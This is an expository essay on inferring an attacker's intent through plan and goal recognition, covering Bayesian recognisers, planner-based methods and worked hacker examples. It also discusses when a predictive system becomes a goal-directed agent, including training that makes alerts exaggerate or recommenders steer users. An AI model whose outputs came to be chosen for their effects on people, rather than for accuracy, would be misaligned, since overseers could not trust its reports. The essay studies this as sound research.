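# Inferring an adversary's intent without becoming a goal-directed agent

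## What would it mean to infer an attacker's intent without being an agent?

Intent inference means judging from an adversary's actions what they want and what they will do next. Soldiers, fraud investigators, police and network defenders all do it, and since the 1970s artificial intelligence researchers have written programs that recognise goals and plans from behaviour. Some of these programs only produce estimates, while others choose their own actions. The two kinds are easy to confuse because a program that predicts what an opponent will do seems as though it must be competing against that opponent.

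Suppose that at two in the morning an unfamiliar address scans a company's file server, sending short probes to find out which of its services answer. Forty minutes later, somebody logs in to the same server with the correct password of an employee in accounts. The defender must work out what is going on from these two events. It could be a thief after the payroll records, an extortion gang that wants to encrypt the disks, or a tester the company hired. It could also be the employee, who couldn't sleep and whose login has nothing to do with the scan.

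Inferring an attacker's intent can mean several different tasks, depending on which property of the attacker the defender wants to predict. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model of another agent very broadly, as a function that takes in some of the interaction observed so far and returns a prediction of some property of that agent.

- *Goal recognition* picks, from a set of candidate goals, the one that the observed actions serve: payroll theft, say, or extortion. The candidates make up the recogniser's hypothesis set, and the recogniser will misfile any intruder whose goal is missing from it.
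- *Plan recognition* adds the steps: scan, stolen password, administrator rights, copy of the database, upload to an outside machine, together with a guess at how far along the intruder is. Many recognisers look the steps up in a plan library, a hand-written catalogue of the known ways to reach each goal.
- *Next-action prediction* estimates P(a | H), the probability of action a after the history H. It needs no goal at all. A table of what past intruders did straight after their first login would be a crude but real predictor.
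- *Attribution* identifies who carried out the attack and, where possible, for what purpose.
- *Belief modelling* asks what the intruder thinks is true: that the login went unnoticed, for instance, or that a decoy server is the real one. It belongs to theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict behaviour from them.

(Underneath all five lies the job of turning raw traffic into events such as "scan" and "login" in the first place. Albrecht and Stone call this activity recognition and leave it out of their survey as a field of its own.)

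A defender can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. If thieves and extortionists both begin by listing the shared folders, the defender can easily predict that step without knowing the attacker's goal. A familiar tool might point to a known gang, but if the gang runs several criminal businesses, the defender still has to guess which one the attack serves.

Inference also tends to be combined with action. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) describes a setting in which whoever is reasoning about the enemy is also trying to counter it. The paper covers three themes, which are recognising the opponent's intent and plan, discovering deception, and formulating a strategy that allows for the opponent's counter-moves. The third involves choosing what to do. The first two don't obviously require it, but a military customer wants all three, so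 developers often build one system to do them all.

### Bounded services and unbounded attackers

The question of whether a system can infer intent without being an agent goes back to a proposal about advanced AI in general. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that a collection of AI services could do the work of a superintelligent agent, so nobody needs to build the kind of agent pictured in much of the early literature on the dangers of superintelligence, which had broad abilities and a single goal it pursued across the whole future. Each service would perform a bounded task with bounded resources, and some would develop new services. His standard example is translation. A translator can benefit from unlimited knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but its task is still only to translate the text it is given, and the task ends when the translation is done.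 He makes a similar point about models that predict what people would approve of, which in his words "are not themselves rational agents".

Drexler accepted that somebody might build a dangerous agent instead of sticking to services, and he proposed using services to protect the world from it. Before any such agent exists, AI "red teams" would invent attacks and "blue teams" would design defences, in simulations that resolve doubts in the hypothetical attackers' favour. Defenders would then deploy well-resourced security systems in advance and watch for threatening physical capabilities, generalising cautiously from the worst attacks the red teams had found. He called this an abstract sketch that raised more questions than it could explore.

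Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, describes a trade-off that also applies to inferring intent. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. An overseer that combined them would need a broad understanding of the world and probably very long episodes in which to carry out and monitor complex plans. Ngo was writing about AI services in general, but his objection is strongest in security, where an opponent has every reason to pick a task that the services were not built for. If keeping up with that opponent takes a system that plans without limits, the defence has brought back the kind of agent it was meant to guard against.

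### Three claims that run together

People say of a good defensive system that it "thinks like an attacker". That can mean three different things.

(a) The system computes plans. Such a program, called a planner, takes a starting state, a goal and the available actions, and searches for a sequence of those actions that reaches the goal. It might work out the shortest route from the accounts login to the payroll database, even if no one takes that route.

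(b) The system represents somebody else's goals. Somewhere inside it is an estimate such as "payroll theft, 70 per cent".

(c) The system's outputs are selected for their effects. Suppose an alerting program earns a higher training score whenever staff disconnect a compromised server, and staff ignore hedged alerts. Training will then favour overconfident alerts. These alerts still look like estimates, but training has shaped them according to how staff respond.

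Only (c) amounts to goal-directedness. In a goal-directed agent, either a search at run time or earlier training selects outputs for the effects they will have, and different effects would have led to different outputs. A purely predictive system estimates what is or will be true, and the process behind it selects those estimates for accuracy.

CADET, a US Army planning aid that Kott and Ownby describe, is a practical example of a system with plenty of (a) and almost none of (b). A commander enters 2 to 20 high-level tasks, and in about 20 seconds CADET expands them into as many as 500 detailed actions, including likely enemy reactions and friendly counter-actions. In a blind comparison over five scenarios, nine officers gave its plans an average of 4.2 out of 10, against 4.4 for plans by human staffs, a difference much smaller than the noise in the scores. The judges never felt that it neglected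 the enemy. Yet CADET does not look ahead and has no model of the enemy's beliefs or desires. One of its rules, for example, adds enemy artillery fire whenever a unit passes through friendly lines within range of enemy guns. Kott and Ownby call the apparent foresight "largely an illusion". If rules can pass for strategic insight, then a system's apparent strategic insight is poor evidence of how it works internally.

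Albrecht and Stone mention chess tutoring systems that model a particular player to point out that player's weaknesses. Such a system represents another mind in some detail but doesn't need to beat anyone.

### A causal test

An estimate and a nudge can look identical on the screen, so claim (c) needs a test that goes beyond reading the output. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) supplies one by defining an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

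The worked example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If q changes to 0.1 and the mouse learns of the change, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will switch to going left.

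The formal version gives each variable in a causal model a second node, its mechanism, which represents the rule that sets the variable's value. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed and looks for mechanisms that respond. The mouse's decision rule responds to a change in where the cheese tends to be. The experimenter then cuts the decision off from everything downstream, so that the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, and repeats the change. If the response disappears, the system had been adapting for the sake of a consequence, and the procedure marks that variable as a decision. A similar test identifies what the mouse values for its own sake. Once its position has no bearing on whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, so position matters to it only as a means. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure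 gives the correct result under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally and can find out about the changes.

Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether its design process is included. If the heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the device alone fails the test. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the device and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward). They conclude that the frozen policy is generally not an agent, while the training process that produced it is. They think the wider reading, which includes the training process, is often the relevant one for spotting goal-directed behaviour. That seems right for a defender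 too, because a frozen alerting program can exaggerate as a result of training that favoured exaggeration for its effects.

Unlike some other formal accounts, *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) leaves out the process that created the system. It starts from the finished machine and looks for a consistent way to read its internal states as beliefs and choices in a partly hidden world. Even a machine with no outputs can then have "actions", though only within the interpretation. This may be a reasonable way to study agency, but it is less useful to someone worried about what a system does to the world.

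A chess engine searches through moves and replies and plays whatever leads to the best position. If we change the game so that delivering checkmate loses, and enter the new rule in the engine's tables, it will play differently. If we also enter that a referee will ignore its moves, the new rule no longer makes one move better than another. The engine therefore passes the test within the game. (If the rules are hard-wired, it behaves like the thermostat, and its programmers have to make the adaptation.) But its goal covers only the game. If winning would make its owner lose a sponsor, it plays the same moves, because nothing in the search represents the sponsor. So a system can be goal-directed and still be narrow, which is roughly the kind of agent Drexler finds acceptable.

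A weather model calculates tomorrow's weather from today's conditions. Suppose a town starts seeding clouds whenever the forecast is dry, so that dry forecasts now help cause rain. The model would keep forecasting dry days and would be wrong more often. It fails the test because it doesn't adapt to the influence of its own forecasts.

Predictors are harder to distinguish from agents once we include the engineers who tune the weather model against past records. Kenton and colleagues analyse a "critic", the part of some reinforcement-learning systems that predicts how much reward an action will bring. Its score is −(R − Y)², where Y is the predicted reward and R the actual one, so only accuracy counts. The procedure still labels the critic a decision-maker, with accuracy as its utility. By the same reasoning, a weather model plus its tuning process is an agent of a sort. The test in its broadest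 form therefore will not separate predictors from agents. It is more useful to ask whether the outputs adapt to what happens because somebody acted on them. If engineers retune the model on records from after the planes began to fly, its forecasts will come to reflect the planes as well as the clouds.

The system around a predictor also matters. The critic is paired with a second component, the actor, which simply follows the critic's output. Neither looks much like an agent alone, but Kenton and colleagues point out that the two together are trying to influence the world and the reward, and that a diagram which leaves the actor out as a decision-maker hides this. The same could be true of an intent recogniser trained jointly with a program that blocks whatever it flags. Kenton and colleagues also re-examine a content recommender that earlier work had judged safe because it maximised the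 clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than actual clicks. If that model comes from past click data, a change in how people react to recommendations changes what the system recommends, so it is steering people after all. The training data had turned a case of claim (b), representing someone's mind, into a case of claim (c). Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict also depends on which variables the analyst includes in the diagram.

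### The two positions

On one view, inferring intent is a bounded task like translation, however much the system has to know. The system takes in events and returns an estimate, and it can know a great deal about attackers without adopting their goals. If the task requires planning, a separate service can plan on request, within limits of time and resources, and return options for people to choose from. Drexler accepts that tactical responses may need machine speed but thinks that strategy can proceed at a human pace. The defender also does not have to improvise as fast as the attacker, given years of earlier red-team work with far greater resources. Drexler has since restated the architecture as "open agencies", which combine human guidance with delegated planning in place of an opaque, unitary agent. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* quotes his view that we feel a sufficiently intelligent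 system must want something because every intelligence we have met is biological and evolved under pressure to survive.

The other position starts from the open-ended attacker, whose goals and methods are not confined to any list the defender holds. To anticipate such an attacker, the defender has to invent new attacks, decide which of them deserve more computation and perhaps probe the intruder to tell them apart. Each of those choices is worth making only for its consequences. Drexler himself writes that thorough red-teaming would need a good working approximation, at least in design, to "technological completion", which means exploring more or less everything that technology could do. It is hard to see what could direct a search of that size except something that plans on a large scale. Ngo expects the pursuit of efficiency to remove people from decisions, as when a chief executive can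 no longer improve on a machine's advice. He also expects unified agents, once built, to overtake collections of services, because their internal structure is more efficient and they optimise harder for their own improvement. On this view, a purely predictive defender will do well against attackers it has already imagined but can be beaten by one it has not.

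## How can a defender recognise an attack plan it already knows?

A predictive system can most easily recognise an attack that somebody has already written down. Qin and Lee, in *Attack Plan Recognition and Prediction Using Causal Networks*, describe how security analysts compile a library of such attacks. The analysts look for weak points in their own network, then pretend to be attackers and work out how to reach a goal through them. Because people do this planning in advance, the program only has to match events against the library, and can represent an intruder's goals without searching for plans itself.

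Matching is still harder than it sounds, because most single actions fit several plans and a competent intruder leaves gaps in the record.

### The simplest explanation and the likeliest

In 1986 Henry Kautz and James Allen proposed explaining a person's observed actions by the smallest set of top-level plans that accounts for all of them. *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) illustrates this rule with a library of four plans: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. Someone gets a gun. Only hunting and robbery include that step, so if the library is complete, the person must be doing one or the other. Then the person goes to a bank. Hunting and cashing a cheque would together explain both actions, but robbery explains them with a single plan, so the program concludes that the person is robbing the bank. If robbery is ruled out, it concludes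 that the person is hunting and cashing a cheque.

The rule ignores how common each plan is. Suppose that on a given day one person in 100 goes hunting, one in ten cashes a cheque and one in a million robs a bank. If hunting and cashing a cheque are independent, one person in 1,000 does both, so before considering any evidence, the innocent explanation is a thousand times more likely than the robbery. Kautz acknowledged that the probabilistic approach had a major advantage over his own because it could handle such differences.

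Charniak and Goldman (1991), in *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*, took that approach. Their program uses its knowledge of the world to build a Bayesian network, a graph that records how the probability of each event depends on others, and then finds the plans with the highest probability. They developed the idea further in a 1993 paper. In its simplest form the calculation is Bayes' rule. For a goal g from the hypothesis set G, and observations O,

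P(g | O) = P(O | g) P(g) / Σ P(O | g′) P(g′),

where the sum runs over every goal g′ in G. P(g) is how common the goal is to begin with, and P(O | g) is how likely somebody with that goal would be to produce these observations.

Neither method handled the passage of time well. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 2013; first appeared in 1999) models how people carry out plans. At any moment, the agent has a "pending set" of actions that earlier actions have enabled. When the agent takes one, that action leaves the set and any actions it enables join. For simplicity, the paper's program treats every pending action as equally likely to come next. To recognise a plan, it simulates this process under each possible goal and keeps the runs that reproduce what the observer saw.

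The program can learn from steps the operator doesn't take. In one example, an operator on a space station opens a panel and starts a generator. Those two steps could complete a plan for more electrical power, or they could begin a plan for more oxygen, which also requires starting the oxygen generator. Suppose two unrelated chores are always waiting as well. If the operator wants power, each chore has probability 1/2 of coming next. If the operator wants oxygen, the oxygen generator is also pending, so each chore has probability 1/3. Each chore the operator does therefore favours power by 3 to 2. After three chores the odds are 27 to 8, and the probability that the operator wanted power has risen from 0.5 to about 0.77.

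Goldman and colleagues also allowed for a recogniser that acts itself, which they said no earlier system they knew of had handled properly. If the recogniser opens the panel on the operator's behalf, the open panel is not evidence of what the operator wants. Their model marks such actions as interventions, following a theory of Judea Pearl's. Network defenders also need to account for their own actions. Once they have disconnected a server, the fact that nobody copies files from it is little evidence of whether the intruder intended to steal them.

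### Filling in the steps nobody saw

Geib and Goldman (2001), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, extended the pending-set model to people who hide what they are doing. Their example is a small library of a hacker's plans. Theft has five steps: *recon* (scanning the system for weaknesses), *break-in*, *gain-root* (obtaining full administrator rights), *steal* (exporting the data) and *clean* (hiding the traces). Vandalism shares recon, break-in and clean, but its distinctive step is *mod-webpage* (defacing a web page). A third goal, *info*, also involves recon. The library puts recon before break-in and break-in before gain-root, while clean can come at various points after break-in. It also lists a visible effect of clean, *deleted-logs*.

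Suppose the defender receives just two reports, first "break-in" and later "deleted-logs", and the program may assume at most three unobserved actions. The program then goes through the following steps.

1. Nobody can break in without scanning first, according to the library, so an unseen recon must have come before the break-in.
2. Deleted logs are an effect, and clean is the action that produces it. An unseen clean must therefore have taken place between the break-in and the report.
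3. These account for two of the three hidden actions. The intruder may have done nothing else, or may have taken one more step that the library allows.

Nine complete sequences, which Geib and Goldman call execution traces, fit these conditions.

| Third hidden action | Traces | Goals that fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Theft or vandalism |
| A second recon | 4 | Any two goals pursued at once |
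| gain-root | 2 | Theft |
| mod-webpage | 2 | Vandalism |

Two traces include gain-root because that step could come before the cleaning or after the report of deleted logs. Two include mod-webpage for the same reason. Theft and vandalism come out equally likely because they have the same number of explanations and nothing in the surroundings favours either goal. The third possibility, a combination of one of them with info, is much less likely.

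None of the nine traces includes steal, because the defender limits hidden actions to three. Stealing requires gain-root first, so a completed theft would need four hidden actions: recon, gain-root, steal and clean. The defender has therefore ruled out that any data has already been stolen, and someone who saw only the final probabilities couldn't tell. Geib and Goldman suggest running the program repeatedly with higher limits, or replacing the limit with a probability for each number of hidden actions, but they leave the choice to future work.

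The same reasoning can reveal a second plan. If the reports are gain-root followed by mod-webpage, no single goal in the library explains both, and both actions require an earlier recon and break-in. Geib and Goldman conclude that the hacker is very probably after both theft and vandalism, although nobody saw the first steps of either.

Some actions are easier to hide than others, so the model can give each action its own probability of going unseen. A machine's owner is much less likely to notice a port scan than an attack that knocks the machine off the network. The example also assumes that every report is true and arrives in the right order, which is a strong assumption when an attacker may be sending the defender false reports.

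### Ranking by cost

A defender would take theft more seriously than vandalism even if the two were equally probable, because a stolen payroll database may cost the company far more than a defaced web page. Judging by probability alone works even less well when the dangerous explanation is also the rarer one, as it usually is. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, in *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior*, point out that a recogniser that reports only the most likely explanation will tend to miss hostile plans, while one that reports every unlikely explanation will produce many false alarms. Their method, utility-based plan recognition, ranks each hypothesis by its probability multiplied by the harm it would do the observer if true.

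In one airport example, a camera shows a passenger bending down, but not whether the passenger is putting a bag down or picking one up. The plan library gives picking up a probability of 0.6 and putting down a probability of 0.4. Picking up has a cost of 0 to the observer, and putting down has a cost of 10 because the passenger may walk off without the bag. The expected costs are therefore 0 and 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the observer ranks putting down first even though it is less likely.

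Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka measured error rates in a simulation of drivers on a two-lane road. Each lane change counted for 10 points, and one observation in ten put the car in the wrong lane. They generated 100 sequences of 20 observations for a driver weaving between lanes and another 100 for a safe driver, then added up the points along each sequence. With an alarm threshold of 50, the system caught all the weaving drivers and cleared 99 per cent of the safe ones. They picked the threshold from the results of the same simulation, so the figures show that a good threshold existed, and error rates would probably be higher in real traffic.

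A defender's preferences can change which hypothesis is ranked first without changing the estimate of what the opponent is doing. In a third example, from simulated air combat, a cowardly opponent makes a turn that could mean running away (probability 0.7) or firing a missile (0.3). Each hypothesis is scored by multiplying its probability by the loss it would cause the observer. If a missile would cause a loss of 10 and an escape no loss, the scores are 3 for the missile and 0 for the escape, so the pilot sees the missile first. If both would cause a loss of 10, the scores are 3 and 7, and the pilot sees the escape first.

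The preferences belong to the decision, even when the program applies them during recognition. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka say that a program could instead apply the preferences afterwards, to the output of essentially any probabilistic recogniser. They build the preferences into recognition for speed, since a separate calculation would have to process every hypothesis, including the very unlikely ones. The algorithm in their earlier paper, *Incorporating Observer Biases in Keyhole Plan Recognition (Efficiently!)* (2007), takes time proportional to N × D × T, where N is the size of the plan library, D its depth and T the number of observations.

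A defender who can do the extra computation has a good reason to report the probability p of a real threat and apply a separate rule for raising the alarm. Otherwise, a guard who sees "bag left behind" at the top of a list may well mistake it for the most likely explanation. If C is the harm from missing a real threat and F is the harm from a false alarm, an alarm is worthwhile when pC > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (C + F). With C = 10 and F = 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. The passenger's probability of 0.4 is well above that, so the guard goes to look, but still knows that the passenger was probably just picking up a bag.

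Ranking by cost doesn't make the recogniser a goal-directed agent, by the causal test in the previous section. The costs depend on what the passenger does, and the calculation doesn't represent what the guards will do after an alarm. If the guards began to ignore every alarm, the program would produce the same ranking. The recogniser would count as a goal-directed agent if somebody kept adjusting the costs until the guards responded as desired.

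### From intrusion alerts to a plan

Real networks produce streams of alerts, many of them duplicate or irrelevant, rather than neat reports such as "break-in". Qin and Lee built a system in the early 2000s to recognise attack plans from such a stream. It first groups duplicate alerts and lowers the priority of alerts that don't matter to the network, such as those about an attack on software the target doesn't run. It then links alerts that seem to belong together, which is called alert correlation. Missed alerts can still leave one attack split into several unconnected groups, so the system uses the plan library to look for links between them.

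Each plan in the library starts as an attack tree, a diagram that breaks a goal into subgoals and the different ways of reaching them. Qin and Lee convert the tree into a Bayesian network, with the final goal at the root and the observable evidence at the leaves, and set the initial probabilities from past data and expert knowledge. They describe classes of attack, such as "exploit server vulnerability", instead of particular exploits, to keep the network small enough to compute with. They criticise Geib and Goldman's library for being too detailed in this respect.

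Qin and Lee tested the system on simulated attack data from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The scenario contained a worm attack on several parts of a network, hidden among many background alerts, and they show the results for one part. Earlier processing had left two separate groups of alerts about a database server. One group contained a buffer overflow attack (which sends a program more data than it can hold to take control of it), a suspicious incoming connection and illegal access to files. The other contained a suspicious outgoing connection and an alert for Loki, a covert channel for sending data out. The library listed both groups as parts of one plan to steal confidential data and export it, so the system joined them.

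As the five alerts came in, the estimated probability of that goal rose from 0.56 to 0.63, 0.74, 0.77 and finally 0.81. The system also predicted later steps. After the first alert, it assigned a probability of 0.67 to the subgoal of taking data directly from the server, and the illegal file access followed. After the outgoing connection, it assigned 0.71 to a transfer through a covert channel, and the Loki alert followed.

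The experiment tested a single attack whose plan was already in the library. Qin and Lee give no error rates, so the results don't show how often the system would assign a similar probability to harmless activity. An estimate of 0.56 after one alert also suggests that much of the final confidence came from the numbers the experts entered. But the experiment shows that a program can connect scattered alerts and predict what kind of move an attacker will make next by calculating probabilities over plans that people wrote for it.

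### Plans missing from the library

Qin and Lee accept that their system cannot connect alerts or predict further steps when an attacker's strategy is not in the library, and that human experts then have to take over. They argue in its defence that experts can make the library as comprehensive as possible and add new attacks as they learn about them.

Leaving a goal out of G amounts to giving it a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise under Bayes' rule. The program divides all the probability among the listed goals. If an extortion gang scans the hacker example's network, breaks in, gains administrator rights and deletes the logs, the program will label it a thief, and the defender won't be able to tell from the output that extortion wasn't on the list.

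Kautz deliberately assumed that the plan library was complete. Without that assumption, he wrote, a recogniser could chain actions into infinitely many plans, and he did not yet have a way to control the search. *Assimilation in Plan Recognition via Truth Maintenance with Reduced Redundancy* (1990) says that systems with pre-stored plans "simply fail" when they encounter a novel plan, and proposes supplying new planning information on demand. Later researchers went further and used a planner to generate the candidate plans.

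Another response is to store only normal behaviour and flag anything that fails to match, as the other half of Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka's system does. They trained this half on 100 noisy copies of one walking path taken from surveillance video, then tested it on copies of that path and of one that curved away differently. At suitable settings, it flagged every deviating path with no false alarms. On 164 normal paths from a commercial tracking system, it wrongly flagged an average of 2.375 per cent. Their only tests of unusual behaviour on that second source were one person who turned back and one who stood still for too long, and the system flagged both.

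Such a system can catch an attack that nobody has written down, provided the attack looks abnormal. If an intruder logs in with the accounts employee's password and opens the files that employee usually opens, those actions may match the normal library perfectly. An alarm shows only that no normal plan fits, so the system has no hostile plan from which to infer what the intruder wants or which step comes next.

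## Does using a planner to recognise plans make the recogniser an agent?

A recogniser with a plan library can miss a payroll theft, even if payroll theft is on its list of goals, when the intruder uses a method that isn't in the library. In 2009 Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner proposed replacing the library with a description of the actions open to the observed agent and using a planner to work out how the agent could reach each goal. This makes recognition more flexible, but the defender now runs a program that searches for the most efficient way to steal the payroll.

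### Replacing the library

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) describes the world in Strips, a standard planning language. A state is a set of facts. Each action has a cost, preconditions (facts that must be true before anyone can take it), and lists of the facts it adds and deletes. For example, logging in to the file server might require the fact "has a valid password" and add the fact "can read the shared folders".

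They began by assuming that the observed agent is perfectly rational. A goal then explains the observations if an optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the same order, possibly with others in between. In one example, an agent is rearranging six lettered blocks into a tower that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees the agent take T off A, take R off E and later pick T up from the table. The shortest plan for each word takes 14 moves. Only "tray" has a 14-move plan that includes all three observed moves, so the program returns only "tray".

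The older approach of matching observations against a plan library is a special case of using a planner. Ramírez and Geffner (2016), in *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing*, translate the library into zero-cost actions, which makes every plan in it optimal and lets an ordinary planner do the matching. They tested this on four team plans from simulated football, including a frontal attack and a retreat. The planner took an average of a fifth of a second or less to check whether a plan fitted the observations. In one check, none of the four plans accounted for five kicks in a row.

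People still have to write the set of candidate goals, G. The planner may find a route to the payroll database that nobody listed, but it can only consider goals in G.

### From costs to probabilities

The 2009 method can fail when an agent takes even a slightly roundabout route. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), Ramírez and Geffner gave the example of an agent crossing an 11-by-11 grid towards one of six possible goals. The agent reaches its goal, but not by a shortest path, so the 2009 method rejects all six. Their new method ranks the goals instead.

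1. The program adds a marker to the action model, a fact that becomes true only when the observed actions have all happened in order.
2. The planner finds the cheapest plan that reaches G with the marker true. The cost of this plan is c(G, O).
3. The planner finds the cheapest plan that reaches G with the marker false. The cost of this plan is c(G, not O).
4. The program converts the difference between the two costs into a likelihood:

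P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(c(G, not O) − c(G, O)))).

5. Bayes' rule combines the likelihoods with the prior probability of each goal to give P(G | O).

The number b measures how close to optimal the defender assumes the agent is. If b is close to zero, the agent hardly cares about cost and every likelihood is close to one half. If b is large, even a small difference in cost makes the lower-cost option almost certain.

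Suppose somebody has logged in as the accounts employee and looked up the address of the payroll database. The defender considers two goals equally likely beforehand, payroll theft (A) and extortion (B), and sets b to 1. A thief can finish in 5 steps by a route that includes both observed actions in order, but would need 7 by any other route. Those actions don't help an extortionist, who would need 8 steps by a route that includes both and 5 by another.

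| Goal | c(G, O) | c(G, not O) | P(O \| G) | P(G \| O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: payroll theft | 5 | 7 | 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88 | 0.95 |
| B: extortion | 8 | 5 | 1/(1 + e³) ≈ 0.05 | 0.05 |

After four planner calls, the defender assigns a probability of about 0.95 to payroll theft, even though nobody has written down a plan for either crime.

A recogniser can choose the wrong goal if it compares only the effort needed to reach each goal by a plan that includes the observations. The agent may have had a much easier way to reach the chosen goal, which would make the observed actions an odd way to pursue it. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) describes such a case, and its model can rank higher the goal that makes the observations less surprising.

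Ramírez and Geffner illustrate a related advantage with a grid on which three goals lie above the agent, the middle one directly above it. The agent cannot move diagonally, and its first move is up. Each goal has a shortest route that starts this way, so the 2009 method cannot distinguish between them. But the move is better evidence for the middle goal, because only an agent heading for a side goal could have started sideways without taking a longer route.

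The formula is also approximate. It assumes that plans become exponentially less likely as they become less efficient, and it uses only the most efficient plan that includes the observed actions and the most efficient plan that doesn't. Suppose a thief has four equally efficient routes and only one includes the observed actions. If the thief picks a route at random, the likelihood should be one quarter. The formula gives one half, because it compares one route of each kind regardless of how many there are.

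### The price of two plans per goal

The method makes two planner calls for every goal in G. Classical planning, in which actions have predictable effects and the starting state is known, is PSPACE-complete. This means that it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and every known algorithm can take exponential time on some cases. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) proves that recognition by cost difference is PSPACE-complete too. A planner can find both of the costs being compared, so finding them is no harder than planning, and finding at least one of them is just as hard.

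Ordinary cases can be much easier. Ramírez and Geffner tested the 2010 method on a hacker domain adapted from Geib and Goldman's work, with up to 20 machines, nine possible actions on each and an average of 15 candidate goals. When half of the hacker's actions were visible, the program took an average of 104 seconds per problem with an optimal planner and 4.4 seconds with a planner that stopped at the first plan it found. With either planner, it ranked the true goal alone in first place in all 15 problems. When only a tenth of the actions were visible, the true goal still always ranked first, but on average about two goals tied for first place.

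The shortcut worked less well on a harder puzzle, in which the agent was spelling one of 20 words with blocks. With half the actions visible, the optimal planner took 1,423 seconds and always had the true word among its top-ranked goals. The quick planner took 53 seconds, but the true word was among its top-ranked goals only 54 per cent of the time. A defender who needs to act while the intruder is still on the network may have to accept a less reliable answer.

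The number of goals can also grow quickly. Three kinds of attack on each of 20 machines give 60 single goals. If the defender allows for an intruder who combines up to three of these goals, G contains 36,050 goals and the method needs 72,100 planner calls. Each new alert changes O, so the program would have to repeat those calls.

Some methods do less planning. *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) needs only one call per goal, although its planner has to handle actions with uncertain outcomes. One of the approximations in the 2009 paper does no search at all. It builds a single rough plan for each goal and counts how many of the observations that plan includes. On the blocks puzzles it took less than half a second, while the exact method took about 20 minutes or more, and its average agreement with the exact answer ranged from 74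 to 94 per cent. (Later researchers have used landmarks, which are facts that every plan for a goal must make true, and trained networks to avoid running a planner.)

### Inefficient intruders and incomplete models

The probability of 0.95 in the payroll example depends heavily on b, which Ramírez and Geffner describe only as a positive constant. With the same costs, the probability of theft is 0.56 when b = 0.1 and above 0.999 when b = 3. A defender who overestimates how efficient intruders are will become far too confident after watching a clumsy one.

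An intruder may also be efficient by a standard that the defender doesn't know. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) points out that most earlier work assumes an optimal agent, and relaxes this assumption by giving the agent a private map of costs. The agent takes the lowest-cost path on its own map, which can look inefficient to an observer who uses a different one. Burglars and network intruders plausibly behave like this, since they want to avoid being caught as well as to take few steps. If every action costs 1 in the defender's model, a slow and quiet route to the payroll database will count as evidence against payroll theft. One response is inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to estimate the agent's costs from its past behaviour.

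The action model may also be wrong. Pereira (2020), in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, notes that most recognisers assume a complete and correct model, whether that model is a plan library or a list of actions. Suppose the thief in the payroll example is exploiting a software flaw the defender has never heard of. The planner cannot use the flaw, so some of the observed actions look like a detour, and c(A, O) rises from 5 to 12. The likelihood of the observations under theft falls from 0.88 to less than 0.01, and the probability of theft falls from 0.95 to about 0.12. The missing attack method has led the defender to think extortion is much more likely.

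Pereira's remedy is to list *possible* preconditions and effects in the model alongside the known ones, and he reports that recognisers adapted to use them are accurate compared with earlier methods. This would help a defender who suspects that a certain login also gives access to the payroll database, but it would help less when nobody has thought of the action.

Ramírez and Geffner's method also assumes that both the agent and the observer know the starting state completely. Intruders usually don't, which is why they scan networks. A model with this assumption can make scanning a required step before a break-in, but it cannot represent the value of what the intruder learns from the scan. An intruder who searches three servers before finding the right one may therefore look inefficient, even if searching was sensible.

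Good test results can hide these problems, because the test data often come from planners too. In the hacker experiment, Ramírez and Geffner took their observations from optimal plans, so their simulated hacker never wasted a step. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* that the field's standard test sets are biased in the same way because they all come from planners that search similarly. The sets also treat each sequence of observations as a separate problem, so they don't show whether a recogniser can identify the same goal when the agent takes a different route.

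Researchers generated five plans for each goal and used them to test a landmark-based recogniser. In one blocks problem with half the actions hidden, it identified the right tower for only one of the five plans. Across the whole set, they measured the share of its selected goals that were correct, and varied how many of the five versions it had to solve for a success to count.

| Share of actions visible | One version of five is enough | All five versions required |
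|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 13% |
| 50% | 90% | 54% |
| 100% | 95% | 93% |

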